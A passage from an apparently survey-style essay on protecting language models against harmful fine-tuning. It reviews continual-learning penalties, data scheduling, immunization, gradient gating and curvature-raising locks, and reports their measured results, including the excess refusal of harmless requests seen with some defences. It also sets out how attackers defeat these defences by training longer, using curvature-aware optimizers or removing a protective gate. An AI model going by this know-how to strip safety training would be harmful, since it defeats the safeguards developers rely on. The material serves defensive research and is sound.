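The constraint should be strong only at the start of the answer. With β at 2 for every token, the harmfulness rate after harmful fine-tuning was only 0.5%, but Llama's mathematics score fell to 2.1, far below where it began. With β at 0.1 for every token, the harmfulness rate was 86.2%. Safety that depends on a few tokens is easy to remove, but also easy to protect for the same reason, provided that whoever protects it controls the training.

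### Safety as the first of two tasks

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as forgetting. They borrow methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. Safety training is the first task, and training on the customer's data is the second. They trained a base Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that sound dangerous, and then fine-tuned it using LoRA.

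The methods differ in which changes they penalize. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its importance to the safety task, as measured by Fisher information. Learning without forgetting penalizes changes in the model's final internal activations on the customer's examples. Dark experience replay (DER) stores some refusals with the token scores the safe model gave them, and penalizes departures from those scores.

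A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them to correct the gradient. When a step that helps the customer's task would raise the loss on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the step. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), training would use (3, 0). A-GEM repeats this comparison at every step, so it does not rely on a task's first gradient to predict the rest of training.

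Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning, then the task score:

| Method | What it holds in place | School mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0%, 24.8 | 6.2%, 95.4 | 46.4%, 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights important for safety | 44.8%, 23.8 | 1.6%, 92.2 | 8.7%, 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | Activity on the customer's data | 2.7%, 20.4 | 2.1%, 94.5 | 4.3%, 18.9 |
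| A-GEM | Loss on stored safety examples | 0.9%, 22.6 | 1.6%, 95.4 | 0.4%, 20.7 |
| DER | Token scores on stored refusals | 0.5%, 22.0 | 0.7%, 94.4 | 0.5%, 18.9 |

Protecting the weights worked worst, leaving much of the damage in mathematics and more than halving the programming score. Protecting the model's behaviour on actual refusals worked much better, and A-GEM matched ordinary fine-tuning exactly in two of the three tasks.

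Every protected model did worse than the ordinary one at mathematics. The protection may really weaken mathematical ability, but the comparison uses only one ordinary run and 500 test problems, so chance can easily move a score by two points. With a Gemma model, however, DER scored higher at mathematics (32.6 against 30.4) and cut harmful answers from 78.8% to 4.0%.

Alssum and colleagues then made a tenth of the customer's data harmful. DER kept harmful answers between 1.7% and 5.9%, and its task scores stayed within 1.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Storing 50 refusals instead of 250 raised its harmful-answer rate in mathematics only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A-GEM's rates were higher, at 6.8% to 16.6%. The rates reported for learning without forgetting are identical to those with clean data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the rate for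 learning without forgetting in mathematics rose to 55.6%.

Models protected by DER refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning, a drawback that these task scores do not measure. The comparison leaves out the safe model before fine-tuning, so some of this excess caution may have been there from the start. Either way, the refusals would be a bigger problem for a customer building a medical helpline than for one sorting film reviews.

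### Choosing what the model learns from

A provider can also leave the loss alone and change the data. Bach and colleagues had found that harmless examples with unusually large gradients do the most damage to safety. Their method takes each batch of examples, discards those with extreme losses, and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. They fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. These are the rates of harmful answers and the task scores, averaged over the stages of training:

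| Model | Ordinary | Random selection | Middling gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7%, 59.1 | 31.1%, 58.9 | 10.2%, 60.9 | 8.4%, 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2%, 46.5 | 31.9%, 46.8 | 18.3%, 46.4 | 13.3%, 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6%, 54.2 | 11.8%, 55.0 | 6.0%, 58.1 | 3.0%, 56.3 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even the smallest gradients gave both Qwen models better task scores, and only Llama paid for its safety.

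The task score averages three tests at every stage, so it reflects retention as well as learning. Right after mathematics training, Qwen3 scored 58.2 with middling gradients and 60.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. By the end, the scores were 58.5 and 50.6. Much of the advantage of using middling gradients therefore came from forgetting less. The method also needs about 51% more computation.

Picking examples by gradient size was meant for benign data. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from LoRA's) introduces a Bayesian data scheduler for data of unknown quality. It trains on the customer's examples and a set of refusals at the same time, and gives each of the customer's examples a weight. The weights always sum to one, and an example's weight rises when its loss is below the weighted average and falls when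 it is above. Since the refusals keep the model bad at predicting harmful answers, harmful examples have high losses, so their weights shrink and they affect the training less and less. The method is Bayesian because it adds random noise to each step, so that the final example weights and model are a sample from the values that are probable given both datasets.

When a fifth of a film-review dataset was harmful, the scheduler cut Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 61.7% to 1.3% and raised accuracy from 92.9% to 93.7%. With a tenth of the data harmful, it raised mathematics accuracy from 15.2% to 18.3% and cut harmful answers from 14.8% to 2.0%. Even when all the data were harmful, the rate of harmful answers was only 1.8%. Because the weights only rank examples against each other, they can't explain that last result, which must be due mostly to the refusals.

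The scheduler weights examples by their loss, not by whether they are harmful. It could therefore also reduce the weight of a harmless example with very high loss, which would matter most to a customer with an unusual task. This problem did not appear on the tasks in these experiments.

One of the scheduler experiments seems to support the idea that safety and adaptability conflict, but other results count against it. In that experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on clean film reviews reached only 81.5% accuracy, and making 5% of the data harmful raised this to 91.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model less able to learn, and that the harmful examples undid this. But with the scheduler, the model reached 93.8% on the clean data with 1.1% harmful answers. Alssum and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, in which accuracy fell from 95.4% on clean film reviews to 94.5%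 when a tenth of the data was harmful.

### A theory of the trade-off

Chen and colleagues try to describe in general how much keeping a model safe reduces its performance on the task. They measure the shortfall on the task as the amount by which the model's task loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, and they measure the shortfall in safety the same way.

In their first setting, the developer adds safety data to the fine-tuning data and multiplies the loss on it by λ. A larger λ protects safety better, with part of the remaining gap shrinking in proportion to 1/λ. The rest depends on how closely the added safety data resemble the data from the original safety training, which the developer may not have. For the task, the theorem is

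cost to the task ≤ λ × sum of D(x) × KL(safe answers to x, task answers to x)

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets, and D(x) is x's share of the safety data. KL is the divergence used earlier to compare two models' predictions. Suppose a tenth of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the answer to each is either a refusal or compliant. If 90% of the answers to each shared prompt are refusals in the safety data and 50% are in the task data, the divergence is about 0.37. With λ at 1, protecting safety then adds at most 0.037 to the task loss. If the datasets share no prompts, it adds nothing.

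The paper's title calls the trade-offs "fundamental", but the theorem gives an upper limit on how much is lost. Proving that a trade-off is unavoidable would require a lower limit, and without overlap the theorem implies no trade-off.

That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that one set of weights can give the task's answers to task prompts and safe answers to all others. The proof relies on this because it compares the trained model with a hypothetical model that does both. It also assumes that training finds the best available weights. The theorem therefore doesn't address the disputed question of whether the two kinds of learning interfere inside shared weights.

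In the second setting, the developer uses no safety data but keeps the weights within a distance ε of the safe model's. The safety loss then rises by at most Lε, where L limits how fast that loss can change nearby. Chen and colleagues derive that the task loss falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2M), where ‖g‖ is the size of its gradient at the start and M limits its curvature.

This last formula omits ε, but it can't hold when ε is very small. If ε is zero, the model cannot change, so it cannot improve. The proof uses a step of length ‖g‖/M, so ε must be at least that large. For a smaller ε, the same argument guarantees an improvement of at least ε‖g‖ − ½Mε². If ‖g‖ is 2 and M is 4, the guaranteed improvement is 0.5 when ε is 0.5 or more, but only 0.18 when ε is 0.1. Keeping the model closer to its starting point therefore strengthens the safety guarantee but reduces how much learning is guaranteed.

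The experiments illustrate the theory but do not test refusals. Chen and colleagues aligned a base Llama-2 on Orca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and counted any rise in the loss on Orca as a loss of safety. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets. Learning to edit code raised the Orca loss least, which they attribute to how little code prompts overlap with Orca's. This explanation goes beyond the theorem, which defines overlap as identical prompts, not similar topics. Limiting how far the weights could move restricted learning more than adding alignment data did, much as preserving weights worked less well than preserving behaviour in the continual-learning experiments.

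### Where a cost remains

Some protections reduce task performance more than others. SafeLoRA projects a finished LoRA add-on onto directions associated with alignment. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that this made two Llama models safer on four datasets but consistently lowered their accuracy. For a Qwen model trained on science questions, it worsened both safety and accuracy. Alssum and colleagues found that when a tenth of the data was harmful, SafeLoRA largely preserved task scores, but between 24.4% and 72.4% of answers were still harmful. The loss in task performance depends a great deal on the method, which fits a trade-off that better methods can shrink.

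Results in English may also make customization look safer than it is. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, depending on the languages of both the training data and the requests. A provider that checks a customized model only in English could miss such an increase.

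Still, the best methods kept most of the model's safety and nearly all of the new skill on the tasks tested, which were mostly short and easy to score.

### When the trainer wants the safeguards gone

All of these protections are part of the training process. DER adds a term to the loss, the scheduler changes which examples count, and Qi's constraint compares each token with the safe model's prediction. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore fine-tune the model without them. Qi and colleagues describe such defences as suited to cases where the defender controls the fine-tuning, and both Alssum and Hu assume that a provider does.

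The attacker's goal also conflicts with safety in a way that a customer's usually does not. One model can be both a mathematics tutor and a safe chatbot because the two roles involve different prompts. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model to comply with the same prompts that safety training taught it to refuse. In the theorem of Chen and colleagues, this is complete overlap. If the harmful data contain no refusals, the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on how much safety the model can lose.

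The successes also do not fully refute the claim that shallow safety and easy customizability are the same property. That claim concerns how easily safety can be removed, while these experiments measure whether it survives one well-run customization. A model that keeps its refusals through that customization can still lose them when someone later fine-tunes it on a hundred harmful examples.

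## Making only harmful fine-tuning slow

Immunization means building resistance to harmful fine-tuning into a model's weights before release. It is meant to make harmful fine-tuning slow or useless while harmless fine-tuning works as before, unlike methods that slow all fine-tuning or keep dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data. This would be impossible if shallow safety and easy customizability were one property.

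### What an immunized model has to do

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for successful immunization. They assume that the attacker's training budget is too small to build a capable model from scratch.

Earlier defences aimed to meet the resistance condition. Let f measure how harmful a model's answers are, and let φ be the most harm the developer will accept. A model has strong resistance if f never exceeds φ, however long the attacker trains it. It has weak resistance if f exceeds φ only after more training steps than the attacker can run.

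Stability means that, before any fine-tuning, the immunized model does ordinary tasks about as well as the original. Generalization means that a defence built from one set of harmful examples also works against others. This is necessary because the developer never sees the attacker's data. A defence built from toxic text might have to resist training on different toxic text or, harder still, on answers to harmful questions.

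Trainability means that the immunized model reaches about the same score on a harmless task as the original, in about the same number of steps. If the original learns to solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems in 500 steps and the immunized model needs 5,000, the immunized model fails this condition even though it eventually reaches 70%.

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, because a model that nobody could fine-tune would still be safe from harmful fine-tuning. They add that without trainability, people who wanted only harmless training would feel pressure to undo the defence. For the identity and trade-off claims, though, trainability is the condition that matters most. Rosati and colleagues recommend testing it on tasks that the model does badly before training, because a model that had lost the ability to learn would still score well on a task it already knew.

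### When a linear model can be selective

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, work out when selective resistance is possible in a very simple model. The developer publishes a matrix θ that turns inputs into features. The user leaves θ alone and trains only a final layer, w. If the rows of X are the inputs and y holds the right answers, the loss is

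loss = ‖Xθw − y‖²

When this is multiplied out, only the term wᵀθᵀXᵀXθw contains w twice. Apart from a factor of 2, the Hessian is therefore

H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

K records how much the data vary in each direction. The condition number κ is the largest curvature in H divided by the smallest. With a suitable step size, gradient descent satisfies

‖wₜ − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w\*‖²

where w\* is the best final layer and wₜ is the layer after t steps. If κ is 100, the limit on the right halves in about 69 steps. If κ is 10,000, it takes about 6,900. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if θ makes κ much larger for the harmful task, makes it no larger for the harmless one, and still allows good performance on the harmless task.

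Suppose the inputs have two directions, with the harmful data varying mostly in the first and the harmless data mostly in the second. Suppose also that the developer publishes θ = diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which stretches the first direction tenfold. Because θ appears twice in H, this multiplies the curvature in the first direction by 100.

| Data | K | H = θᵀKθ | Condition number, before → after |
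|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | diag(1, 100) | diag(100, 100) | 100 → 1 |
| Harmful | diag(100, 1) | diag(10,000, 1) | 100 → 10,000 |

The harmless task is now as easy as it can be for gradient descent, and the harmful task has a condition number a hundred times higher than before. At least in this model, the two kinds of training are separate enough for a developer to slow harmful training while speeding up harmless training.

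If the two datasets have the same K, they also have the same H for every θ, so their condition numbers are always equal. Zheng and colleagues note that selective resistance also fails when the main directions of the two datasets, sorted by size, line up perfectly. More generally, if the harmful data vary between c₁ and c₂ times as much as the harmless data in every direction, the same formula shows that the harmful condition number can be at most c₂/c₁ times the harmless one. In the example, the multiples run from 0.01 to 100, so the limit is 10,000, and θ = diag(10, 1) reaches it. If they ran from one half to two, the limit would be four.

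H also depends on the inputs but not on the answers. Two tasks with the same questions and different answers have the same Hessian, so no choice of θ can slow training on one without slowing training on the other. This would be a serious problem for a defence against training on borderline questions, such as those about chemistry, where the harm depends on how the model answers.

Real fine-tuning usually changes the whole model, and the Hessian then depends on the answers too. Zheng and colleagues still report that their training method, which raises the condition number for the harmful task and lowers it for the harmless one, also worked on two kinds of image network. But a large condition number mainly hinders plain gradient descent. Newton's method corrects each step for curvature, and Rosati and colleagues suggest using it to test defences that assume an attacker will use only gradients.

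### Why the harmful gradient must also be small

The inequality for gradient descent is an upper limit, so training can go much faster than it suggests. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a large condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

The harmful Hessian from the example shows why. Let the harmful loss be ½(10,000a² + b²), and suppose the developer releases the model at a = 1 and b = 1, where the loss is 5,000.5. The gradient is 10,000 in the a direction and 1 in the b direction. One step with a learning rate of 1/10,000 takes a to zero and b to 0.9999, which cuts the loss by 99.99%, to about 0.5, even though κ is 10,000. If the developer had instead released the model at a = 0 and b = 1, the gradient would have been 0 in the a direction and 1 in the b direction, and the same step would have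 barely reduced the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the loss that remains. For small learning rates, and measuring loss from its minimum, it has the form

loss after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × initial loss − c × (weighted sum of squared gradient lengths)

where c depends on the learning rate. A large κ keeps the first term close to the initial loss, and small gradients keep the second term from subtracting much. (As printed, the sum leaves out the gradient at the released weights. The inequality fails in the example without it, so it has to be included.) A defender should therefore release the model on a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and exact gradients, neither of which holds for a language model, so the theory is a guide to designing a defence and cannot guarantee that it works.

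### BECON

Nguyen and colleagues turned this theory into a training method called BECON, which trains a model on refusals and adds two kinds of term to the loss. The first simulates a short step of harmful training and penalizes the resulting fall in harmful loss. For a step of length ρ, that fall is about ρ times the length of the harmful gradient, so the penalty shrinks the gradient and creates a plateau. The second raises an estimate of the condition number. BECON splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups, calculates each group's gradient, and makes the longest gradient longer and the shortest one shorter. This avoids calculating the full Hessian, which would be impossible for a large model.

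They applied BECON to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the model on harmful data alone. The table compares BECON with two earlier defences, TAR and RepNoise, by the percentage of answers that a moderation model judged harmful after a given number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |
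| RepNoise | 13.02 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |

BECON almost completely blocked a short attack but lost most of its effect after 50 epochs. Under Rosati's conditions, this is weak resistance. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

They also measured accuracy after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks:

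| Harmless task | Model without immunization | Model with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST2) | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| Sorting news by topic (AGNews) | 84.10% | 88.47% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.17% | 15.97% |

BECON greatly slowed harmful fine-tuning but did little damage to harmless fine-tuning, even though nothing in its loss protects it. This is evidence against the claim that shallow safety and easy customizability are two sides of one property.

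The loss in mathematics may come from safety training in general rather than from BECON in particular. In another experiment, a Llama-2 model with ordinary safety training reached 12.23% after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics data, while the BECON model again reached 15.97%. If the two experiments used the same set-up, as the identical BECON figure suggests, ordinary safety training reduced trainability more than BECON did.

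These results only partly test trainability as Rosati defined it. They give each model's final accuracy but not how many steps it took to get there. They also omit the scores before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the models had to learn about film reviews or news. The loss of existing abilities is clearer. BECON lowered scores on a set of science questions from 76.30% to 71.74% and on a test of everyday reasoning from 58.96% to 55.26%, although scores on a test of truthfulness improved.

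The plateau term reduced harmful answers more than the condition-number term did. When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 23.94% of the time. The condition-number term alone reduced this to 20.13%, the plateau term alone to 10.40%, and both together to 3.72%. This supports the argument that a small harmful gradient matters at least as much as a large condition number.

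BECON's extra terms also helped a model trained to forget hazardous biology resist relearning it. After brief retraining on that material, accuracy on a biology test rose from 26% to 51% without BECON and stayed at 26% with it. In a harder version of the test, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

### Older defences under stronger attacks

TAR and RepNoise were among the first defences for open-weight language models. RepNoise (2024) pushes a model's internal activity on harmful answers towards random noise, so that harmful training has less to build on. TAR (2025) simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the model to stay safe after them. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Few Steps Further* that a re-test by Qi, Wei and others overturned the original conclusions about both defences. Changes as minor as a different random seed could be enough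 to overturn them.

TAR also greatly reduced the model's performance, even before any attack. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR version of Llama 3 scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of the drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) combine safety and ability in one score. They fine-tune a model to recover hazardous biology knowledge and test it at regular intervals. For each test, they multiply the model's error rate on hazardous questions by its accuracy on general ones, then average the results over the run. TAR scored lowest of eleven models, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 0.19 (0.75 × 0.25), so TAR's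 low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, as in Hossain's test. A small Microsoft model with no special defence scored highest, at 0.358.

For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging version of each attack that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and usefully the model complied. Under the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Five of them were defended versions of Llama 3. One defence, TAR, reduced the worst score by 0.12. Another, CRL, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it. In preliminary tests, larger models were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93.

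They then applied each of seven defences to three models, producing 21 more defended models. On two of the three base models, four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attacks.

The same defences could do much better against a weak attack. A defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings. Under the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82.

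TamperBench did not test trainability, so it provides little evidence about the trade-off claim. Most of the defences also added so little resistance to strong attacks that we cannot infer from their side effects what side effects a much more resistant defence would have.

### Why resistance wears off

Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen published defences, looking for a common reason for these failures. Twelve try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn, but try to make its general ability collapse in the process, so that the resulting model is useless to the attacker.

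These defences differ more in their training methods than in their aims. Some train refusals to survive small changes to the model's weights or internal activity. Others remove useful information from the model's activity on harmful text. A third approach simulates an attack and trains the model so that it either still refuses afterwards or becomes useless. A fourth ties progress on harmful data to a loss of general ability. *Self-Destructive Language Model* does this by training the gradients for harmful data and general ability to point in opposing directions. For small training steps, improving general ability should therefore also make the model worse at producing harmful answers.

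All of these methods are designed for a limited attack. A defence might protect the model within a certain distance of its released weights, or for the length of the simulated attack, but nothing maintains the protection after release. An attacker who keeps training can move the model beyond the protected region.

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open models, trained each defended model on harmful data in three settings, and measured harmfulness and ability during training. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale that Hossain used. In the strongest setting, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

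The table shows how differently three of the defences behaved under the strongest attack:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness, release → end | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |

Vaccine, which trains refusals to survive disturbances in the model's activity, failed under attack, and the model lost no ability. CTRAP is designed to make the model collapse under harmful training, but the model lost only a modest amount of ability. The attack on VAA's Qwen model produced harmful answers but badly damaged the model.

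VAA also provided the one clear success. It perturbs the model's weights during training and emphasizes the safety examples the model handles worst. On Zephyr, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 in every setting. But the defended model's general ability at release was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. This is consistent with a trade-off between resistance and ability at release, but trainability has not been measured.

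Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested no method that removes harmful information from the model's activity. Their six defences did not include the one in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, so their results don't settle whether its reported success holds up. VAA might also have failed under a longer attack than any they ran.

### Preparing for longer attacks

If a defence fails because it prepared for too short an attack, a developer can simulate a longer one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a method called PATCHER. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for hundreds of steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model to refuse both as it is and with δ added:

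loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers, and α sets how much weight the attacked version gets. A long simulated attack takes a lot of computation, so PATCHER reuses each δ for many training steps before calculating a new one. Even so, training with PATCHER took about 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The main tests fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples. The table shows what percentage of harmful requests from two collections the model then answered fully. BeaverTails was also the source of PATCHER's simulated attacks.

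| Source of harmful examples | AdvBench, ordinary safety training → PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary safety training → PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% → 18.2% | 58.6% → 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% → 37.1% | 66.6% → 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% → 71.4% | 71.1% → 57.3% |

PATCHER's gains are large when the real attack resembles the simulated one and much smaller when it does not. It also protected a larger model, Llama-3-8B, less well. That model answered 56.4% of harmful AdvBench requests with PATCHER and 90.7% without. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but lengthening it further helped less. Some changes to the attacker's training pushed the average rate of harmful answers above 60%, although ordinary safety training did even worse under the same conditions.

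*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* raises the possibility that a model trained to resist large changes to its weights might also become hard to teach. After LoRA training, the PATCHER model solved only 16.6% or 20.0% of mathematics problems, depending on the size of the add-on, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that small updates may not be enough to teach a model trained to withstand limited changes.

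The comparison with other models does not support this explanation for PATCHER. The model with ordinary safety training scored 16.0% with both sizes of add-on, and PATCHER did no worse. Only Booster did worse, at 8.0% and 4.3%. Yet in Nguyen's experiments with Llama-2, Booster was the best of the five methods at learning mathematics from clean data, scoring 16.53% against 12.23% for ordinary safety training. The same defence can therefore seem to reduce trainability in one set-up and improve it in another, so it is hard to infer a general trade-off from either.

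### Blocking harmful gradients

The most selective of these methods stops harmful examples from changing most of the model at all. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, add a gate after the model's last layer. If h is the model's activity at a token, written as a row of numbers, the gate first computes

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

This only rescales h, and a second component reverses the rescaling, so the model's answers stay the same. The gate matters during training, when gradients pass back through it. Every term of the gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so the gradient vanishes when both are zero.

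The developer builds W from directions in which harmful examples have almost no activity. Suppose the activity has two dimensions and harmful examples are active only in the first. Then W can be diag(0, 1). A harmful example with activity (3, 0) gives hW = (0, 0), so its gradient disappears. A harmless example with activity (3, 2) gives hW = (0, 2), so its gradient remains. In practice, the gate blocks an example when the length of hW divided by the length of h falls below a threshold.

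Huang and colleagues tested the gate on a Qwen and a Llama model with three collections of harmful examples. In all six cases, the models answered exactly as many harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning as before it. In one case, Llama's rate stayed at 1%, while an unprotected copy's rate rose to 74%. The researchers had set the threshold to block every harmful example in the developer's collection. This threshold also blocked the attacker's examples, which left almost no data to train on.

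The gate let through every harmless example from two of the collections, but only 79% of those from BeaverTails for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so up to 31% of harmless examples would teach the model little or nothing. The experiments did not measure how well the models learned from the examples that passed. Still, the high pass rates suggest that a model's activity often separates harmful from harmless data well enough for selective blocking, as the earlier experiments with probes would predict.

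The gate works only if users cannot alter it. Huang and colleagues assume that the developer protects the gate, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations, and they exclude attacks that remove or bypass it. Someone with an ordinary open-weight model could delete the gate and fine-tune the rest.

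## Making all fine-tuning slow

A developer could make all fine-tuning fail instead of trying to tell harmful training from harmless training. People could then run the model but not retrain it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), which rewrites a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but its loss becomes extremely curved. This kind of defence does make a model less adaptable as it makes it more resistant to harmful training.

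### How curvature limits the step size

Each step of gradient descent subtracts the slope of the loss times the learning rate from a weight. For a model with a single weight, x, and the loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, the slope is hx, so a step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηh)x. In the table, x starts at 1 and the learning rate is always 0.01.

| Curvature h | x after one step | After two | After three |
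|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 300 | −2 | 4 | −8 |

At a curvature of 50, the weight moves steadily towards the minimum. At 150, it overshoots on every step but still gets closer. At 300, each step doubles the distance and quadruples the loss, so training diverges. In general, if L is the highest curvature, learning rates up to 1/L are safe, rates between 1/L and 2/L can make training oscillate, and higher rates can make it diverge.

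With one weight, a smaller step fixes the problem, and a learning rate of 1/300 would reach the minimum in one step. But a model with many weights also has to make progress in much flatter directions. If the curvature is 100 million in one direction and 1 in another, the safe learning rate is one hundred-millionth, and halving the distance in the flatter direction takes about 69 million steps. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so a very small update may not change the stored number. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at rates below about one millionth, and they try to push the safe rate below that level.

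They support the approach with standard results on how many steps are enough to reach a given accuracy. The number grows with L² for ordinary gradient descent and with √L for Nesterov's accelerated method, which is the best possible method that uses only gradients. The guarantee of fast training therefore weakens as L rises. This doesn't prove that every run will be slow, just as a large condition number alone didn't in the work of Nguyen and colleagues, so experiments are needed to measure how well the lock works.

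### Raising the curvature without changing the answers

A weight matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. A network with three weights, a, b and c, that predicts cbax from an input x shows how they affect curvature. The slope of the prediction with respect to c is bax, which changes with a at the rate bx. Multiplying b by 10,000 therefore multiplies this part of the curvature by the same factor.

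Rosati and colleagues prove a version of this for deep networks:

largest curvature ≥ p × σ × q × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ is the largest singular value of one weight matrix, p and q depend on the data and the rest of the network, and the cosines measure how closely the three factors' directions align. If a cosine is zero, the formula gives no guarantee, so a developer has to test to find out how far to raise σ.

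SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a chosen number and adds layers that cancel the extra stretching. A model with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. It predicts u × v, the right answer is 2, and the loss is ½(uv − 2)². If both weights are 1, the prediction is 1, and one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves it to about 1.02. If u is 10,000 and v is 0.0001, the prediction is still 1, but the slope with respect to v is 10,000 times steeper, and a step with the same learning rate moves the prediction to just over a million.

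Rewriting ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds.

### What the tests found

The rewritten model's scores on four general tests changed by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B models with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight separately. In one experiment, a model relearned hazardous biology it had unlearned, and in the other, a model learned to give harmful answers. They changed five randomly chosen layers and tried five learning rates, with three runs at each. They counted a run as diverged when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

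The table gives the average final scores at the lowest and highest learning rates. No run diverged without SpecDef. With SpecDef, an asterisk means that some but not all of the three runs diverged, and all three diverged in cells without one.

| Task and learning rate | No SpecDef | Multiplier 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 0.000001 | 0.62 | 0.42* | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Biology, 0.00003 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
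| Harmful answers, 0.000001 | 0.62 | 0.67* | 0.62* | 0.04 |
| Harmful answers, 0.00003 | 0.75 | 0.25* | 0.16 | 0.03 |

With a multiplier of 2,500, every biology run diverged at every learning rate. The harmful-answer runs needed a multiplier of a million to do the same. With TAR, an earlier defence, the biology score stayed at 0.31 at the lowest learning rate but passed 0.6 after about 66 steps at the highest.

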